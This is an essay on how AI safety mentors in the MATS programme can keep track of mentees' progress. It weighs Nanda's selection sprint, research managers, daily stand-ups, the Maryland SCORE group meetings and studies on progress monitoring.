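Nanda chooses scholars largely by the research they produce in pairs during a two-week sprint, and the main outcome he reports is their later work in pairs over 12 weeks. People who do well in the sprint would probably do well afterwards under many kinds of supervision. Nanda reported all the figures for his stream himself, and he has no comparison group.

Nanda helped 8 to 10 of the people who narrowly missed a place after the exploration phase of MATS 8.0 to write papers from their sprint projects. If about 24 people missed out that time, as in later rounds, a third or more of them produced a paper without 12 weeks of check-ins. Those papers may have been less substantial, and Nanda's help may have taken many hours. Still, a strong applicant with a promising two-week result seems to have a fair chance of writing something up even without a place.

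Long hours may also explain some of the output. A Team Shard fellow who attended from January to March 2026 estimated in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* that most mentees worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays and some more at weekends. Weekdays alone would total 600 to 720 hours over 12 weeks, compared with the official 480. This is one person's impression from another stream, but Nanda's scholars were in the same cohort. They also have funding, computing power and, in many cases, extra months to finish through an extension.

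However, Nanda reports that Conmy and Engels, who had each written several strong interpretability papers before joining the stream, said he still added a fair amount of value. This is some evidence that the meetings help even talented researchers, though both men went on to work for him. The beginners' progress is weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had little experience of interpretability, and Nanda thought they were doing fantastically halfway through, but they were in the stream because he had already seen them learn quickly in the exploration phase.

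A fairer test would compare scholars just above Nanda's cut-off with people just below it. This may be possible, because Conmy runs his own MATS stream and MATS's *Arthur Conmy* says he interviews sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take. Conmy's scheduled contact with his scholars is a weekly group meeting. If his recruits from the sprint published about as much as Nanda's weakest successful candidates, the long check-in for each pair would look less important than the selection. With eight places per round, the comparison would need several years of results.

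## Research managers, stand-ups and group status meetings: frequent contact that takes less of the mentor's time

Nanda spends about 18 hours in meetings for each paper, and Perez can only skim many of the updates he receives. A mentor with even less time can have other people check in with the mentee between meetings, or can hear from several mentees at once. MATS pays research managers to meet its scholars every week, some project teams hold daily stand-ups of their own, and a computer science group at the University of Maryland replaced weekly individual meetings with short group meetings.

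### What a research manager does

MATS used to offer scholars optional coaching on things like planning, productivity and communication. The coaches didn't usually meet the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor could see different coaches, which made it hard to notice problems the scholars shared. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes a different system that Ethan Perez and a MATS coordinator in London tried in autumn 2023. The coordinator held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's scholars and asked how the project was going, what was slowing it down, how much computing power it needed, and whether the scholar had any feedback for Perez.

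Perez then got a weekly report on all his scholars. He said these notes gave him "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished he had started sooner, though his published norms still include a one-to-one meeting every four weeks. MATS made the new system its standard offer the following winter.

*About my Job*, written by a research manager who worked mostly with extension scholars in London in 2025, describes weekly meetings of about 30 minutes with each scholar. They discussed progress, well-being and planned experiments, set goals for the following week and worked out what to ask the mentor. The manager also spent roughly an hour per scholar on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts or sorting out access to computing. A manager can also offer daily stand-ups and written updates, but some scholars had little more than a brief weekly progress check.

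The mentor's meeting is mostly about the research, so the manager hears about many things that would never come up there. One scholar in the winter 2023–24 cohort realised they were almost constantly short of sleep when a manager asked what exactly was slowing the work down. Another said their manager had resolved serious problems within the group.

Scholars may also find it easier to admit to a manager that they are stuck, and Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that some hold back from mentors who will assess them. Single comments from two mentors describe what a second check-in is for. One said that the manager's meetings brought up confusion and dissatisfaction that the mentor would otherwise have noticed much later or not at all, so the mentor could deal with them at the next meeting. The other switched from group to individual meetings because of feedback scholars had given the manager.

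Using a research manager works only if scholars trust the manager, who also reports to the mentor. MATS planned to share summaries with the scholar's consent, and the London manager removed anything sensitive from the notes. A scholar who worries about an endorsement may still prefer to say nothing.

### What a research manager can miss

That winter, 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Managers' research experience varies a lot. One manager, who wrote *About my Job*, studied aerospace engineering and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. Other managers can review code or help with engineering.

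The London manager found that deep technical knowledge is often unnecessary, because a scholar can benefit from discussing priorities and uncertainties in quite general terms. In the invented hint experiment from earlier, a manager might ask what the mentee would do with only one day left, which could be enough to make the mentee check the word search before adding four datasets. But a manager who has never run such an experiment would probably not wonder why 54 of the 300 replies had no final answer. The manager might then tell the mentor that the project is on track and expanding to new datasets, without mentioning the missing answers, the one detail that would have worried the mentor.

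A mentor who relies on these reports therefore still needs to look at the results doc. The manager also has to be willing to criticise. The London manager found this difficult and warned that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a scholar to run uninformative experiments.

### What scholars and mentors reported

MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort at the end of its ten-week research phase. Of the 63 scholars, 56 completed the final survey, and 92% of those had met a research manager at least once. Judging by MATS's totals and averages, about 15 mentors answered the questions on research management.

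| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending research management | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Median increase in amount accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Median productive hours gained | 10 | 4 |
| Average productive hours gained | 21 | 8.9 |
| Median grant they would accept instead | $1,000 | $3,000 |

MATS scholars rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. The median scholar considered research management a small part of the programme's value. An experienced solo researcher said they hadn't needed a manager to stay on track.

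The estimates of time and output don't match well. Ten extra hours is only 2.5% of a 400-hour research phase, but the median scholar claimed a 10% gain in output. The difference could be because managers steered scholars towards more useful work without adding to their hours. But scholars may also have picked a round number, since nobody can observe how much they would have done without the meetings.

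The mentors' four hours come to less than half an hour a week. If the London manager's figures are typical and the follow-up hour recurs every week, a manager spends 15 hours on each scholar over ten weeks, or 45 hours on a mentor's three scholars. Saving the mentor time would not justify this by itself, but most of the benefit probably comes from help that scholars would not otherwise get. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of this help, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time.

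The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports a later survey of scholars in the extension that began in April 2024, when scholars work more independently and usually see less of their mentors. Of the 36 scholars, 16 responded at the end of the extension and 18 about five months later. They largely found research management very helpful, and more so than in the main phase. Some junior scholars weren't sure what to use a manager for, and respondents asked managers to be more proactive so that nobody would be overlooked. An optional service is likely to miss people who don't know they need it, which is a good reason to make the first few meetings compulsory.

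### Should scholars write the reports themselves?

When MATS explained its move to research management, one reader suggested that managers gradually stop writing reports for mentors and help scholars write their own. The reader considered "managing up" (communicating well with a mentor and getting what you need from them) one of the most important soft skills in research.

A research manager agreed that learning to manage up matters but replied that scholars have very little time in the main phase. The manager argued that they could learn this elsewhere, while the chance to work closely with an expert mentor is rarer. The manager suggested a workshop late in the programme or more practice during the extension, and had sometimes asked scholars to edit the reports before they went to Perez.

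The time it takes seems a weak objection to having scholars write a short report themselves. Perez's mentees already write daily updates, and a weekly summary might take another 20 minutes. A better reason for the manager to keep writing something is that scholars leave out what they are embarrassed about or haven't noticed. The scholar could write about the research, and the manager could add two or three lines about anything the scholar has agreed to share.

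### A scholar's week on Team Shard

*MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, published in May 2026 by a Team Shard fellow, describes research managers as surprisingly helpful and compares them to life coaches who specialise in research. The mentors gave detailed criticism of experiments, mostly on Thursday mornings, when the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week.

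These meetings were valuable for precise feedback but sometimes "a little soul-crushing", because the fellow would learn that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The fellow's week revolved around Thursday, and other scholars on the team said that Friday felt like limbo. The fellow advises replying quickly to a mentor's midweek Slack message, since the mentor probably has a few free minutes and the feedback is valuable. A research manager's Monday check-in would have replaced the mentor's feedback only if the manager could recognise a doomed experiment.

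Some of the post's practical advice would make hidden problems easier to find. The fellow recommends ending the weekly slides with an appendix of example prompts and training data, which mentors can check for omissions. The fellow also regrets not keeping a log of mistakes, after repeating some and having to rerun otherwise sound experiments. A research manager could ask about such a log every week without understanding each entry.

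Chatting with other scholars at dinner prevented two larger mistakes. The fellow was considering two ideas and learned only from these conversations that other researchers were already pursuing them.

### Stand-ups without the mentor

A stand-up makes this kind of exchange less dependent on luck. The format comes from Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Everyone meets for up to 15 minutes a day and answers three questions, which match the Last, Next and Blockers of Perez's updates. Some megastream projects already hold stand-ups without the mentor.

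Suppose three people are working on the hint experiment. One says she will spend the day extending the code to new datasets, and another tells her he wrote most of that code last week. He might also recognise the cause of the missing answers, because the same length limit ruined one of his runs. The mentor might take days to point out either thing, and a research manager probably couldn't. If all three are beginners, though, they may agree every morning to continue an experiment without realising it isn't worth running.

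A 15-minute daily stand-up takes 15 hours per person over 12 weeks. A mentee would spend less time writing daily updates, about ten hours, but the stand-up takes none of the mentor's time. Two scholars who share a desk and talk all day would gain little from it.

Most research on stand-ups concerns software companies. For *The Daily Stand-up Meeting* (2016), Stray, Sjøberg and Dybå interviewed 60 people and observed 79 meetings of 12 teams in Malaysia, Norway, Poland and the UK. People liked sharing information and solving problems together, but disliked reporting their status to a manager and complained about meetings that were too frequent or too long.

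*Daily Stand-Up Meetings Start Breaking the Rules* (Stray, Moe and Sjøberg, 2018), a related study covering 15 teams and 102 observed meetings, describes the complaints in more detail. When the person running the meeting called on team members in turn, they tended to report to that person and ignore each other. One participant compared such meetings to a daily oral exam. A developer said the team's best stand-up was probably on a day when the usual leader was absent. This gives some support to leaving the mentor out, although a scholar who dominates the conversation could cause the same problem.

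The researchers transcribed eight meetings and found that the three standard questions took up only 34% of the words. Another 31% went to discussing problems and solutions, which Scrum teams are supposed to postpone but which participants valued most. Of the three questions, the one about the previous day took the most time and rarely led to useful discussion, so Stray and colleagues recommend dropping it. A research team should be more careful about dropping it, because somebody who says only "I'm adding four datasets today" gives the others no chance to question yesterday's result. The team could put results in writing before the meeting and spend the 15 minutes on whatever looks odd.

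Developers disagree about the value of daily stand-ups. Stray, Moe and Bergersen surveyed 221 developers recruited through two Reddit forums for *Are Daily Stand-up Meetings Valuable?* (2017). Of those who attended stand-ups and rated them, 45% were positive, 37% negative and 19% neutral. Junior developers tended to be more positive, while senior developers and people in teams of 12 or more were more negative. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, so developers overall could be less divided than these figures suggest.

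MATS scholars resemble the junior developers in experience, but their work is often closer to that of the senior developers, who complained that a complex task may show little progress from day to day. None of these studies measured whether teams with stand-ups found mistakes sooner or produced better work, so they are more useful as a guide to running a stand-up than as evidence that a research project needs one.

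### SCORE: three short group meetings a week

Michael Hicks and Jeffrey Foster adapted Scrum for a research group. As new professors at Maryland, they had met each PhD student once or twice a week for half an hour or an hour. This worked when they had two or three students each, but then they took on more students and other duties filled their calendars. In *Adapting Scrum to Managing a Research Group*, Hicks and Foster (2010) explain that the fixed slots were too long for a progress report and too short for a hard technical problem. It could take a week to discover that a student was struggling, another to see that their advice hadn't helped, and perhaps a third to get the student back on track.

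They called their new system SCORE, short for "Scrum for Research". The whole group meets on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Fridays for 15 minutes, standing up. Each person spends a minute or two describing progress, obstacles and next steps, and the professors report on their own work too. Professors and students save technical discussion for separate meetings, which they arrange only when they need one. These may last 15 minutes or three hours. A senior student who is doing well might go two weeks without one, while a student close to a paper deadline might have one every day.

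Hicks and Foster say they can now usually tell after a couple of status meetings that something is wrong. In the earlier illustration, three evenly spaced status meetings a week reveal a problem sooner, on average, than one thorough weekly meeting if each brief report has more than about a 43% chance of revealing it. That chance seems plausible for a student who is stuck and says so, or who gives the same report three times, but too high for a flaw in the data, because nobody shows data in a two-minute report.

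About a year and a half after the change, 13 students answered a survey, and eight of them remembered the old system. On a five-point scale, those eight rated their contact with other students a median of 2.5 points higher than before and their contact with other faculty 2 points higher. Contact with their own adviser rose by only half a point, but the regular individual meetings had ended. None of the eight rated anything worse under SCORE.

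Students said that frequent meetings kept them making progress and that it was comforting to hear about other people's bad weeks. When they were stuck, someone else in the room had often solved the same problem. Eight of the 13 students saw no real drawbacks. Two junior students found the meetings too short to learn much about others' work. Another student said it had become harder to set aside a day or two for vague ideas, because most junior students would be unwilling to report that as their progress. Perez's daily updates could also discourage this kind of exploration.

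The survey is small, the students' own advisers ran it, and the eight students had to recall how things were more than a year earlier. The group also gained a weekly lunch and shared offices, which may explain some of the improved contact between students. Nobody compared papers or time lost to mistakes.

The students' enthusiasm is also surprising given the software research, which found that developers lose interest when colleagues work on unrelated tasks. The Maryland students mostly had their own projects, and up to about 12 people attended. Perhaps they listened because they worked in the same field and would spend years together. Scholars who share a mentor for 12 weeks but study quite different problems may have less reason to listen.

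Hicks and Foster rejected emailed reports as a permanent substitute because people can ignore them and feel less accountable, and because a clarifying question sent to the whole group feels like spam. They had used email only occasionally, so they did not fairly test daily written updates. A Slack thread reduces the spam problem, and MATS scholars who work in the same office already have a community.

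A busy mentor would find SCORE's on-demand meetings the hardest part to copy, because Hicks and Foster kept large blocks of time free for them, which somebody with a full-time job elsewhere can't do. But when outside collaborators didn't attend the status meetings, the group often scheduled a weekly research meeting with them, and found that the two kinds of meeting worked well together. A remote mentor is in much the same position as those collaborators. A MATS stream could hold the status meetings without the mentor, keep the weekly hour with the mentor, and give most of that hour to whichever project needs it.

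### Does reporting progress help by itself?

All these arrangements make mentees check their own progress more often, which might help even if nobody gives them advice. *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) combined 138 studies with almost 20,000 participants. Each study randomly assigned people either to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress towards a goal or to a control group.

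On average, the programmes improved results by 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the typical participant did better than about 66% of the control group. The effect was 0.47 when people reported their progress to somebody and 0.55 when they monitored it in public, but only 0.19 when they kept it private. The effect was also larger when people wrote their progress down (0.43) than when they didn't (0.29). These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result because the studies also differed in other ways.

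The overall effect may be smaller than 0.40. A standard correction for studies that may have gone unpublished because their results were disappointing reduced it to 0.19. Harkin and colleagues think this correction lowers the estimate too much when studies vary as much as these did, and the larger studies alone gave 0.33.

These studies are very different from AI safety research. All but one concerned health goals, such as losing weight or lowering blood pressure. A dieter knows the goal and can measure progress on a scale, while a mentee may be working steadily towards something that isn't worth doing. Still, the studies support the modest claim that an update has some value even when the mentor never answers it, particularly if the mentee believes somebody will read it.

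The effect also depended on what people monitored. Tracking a behaviour, such as what they ate, changed that behaviour (an effect of 0.79) but did not reliably improve the outcome they wanted. Tracking an outcome, such as their weight, improved it (0.62) but did not reliably change any particular behaviour. If research works at all similarly, mentees who report how many experiments they ran may just run more of them, so it would be better to report what they have learned. In the hint experiment, a mentee could write "I still can't tell whether the 25% is real" rather than "I ran 300 questions", so that the reader knows how far they have got with the question.
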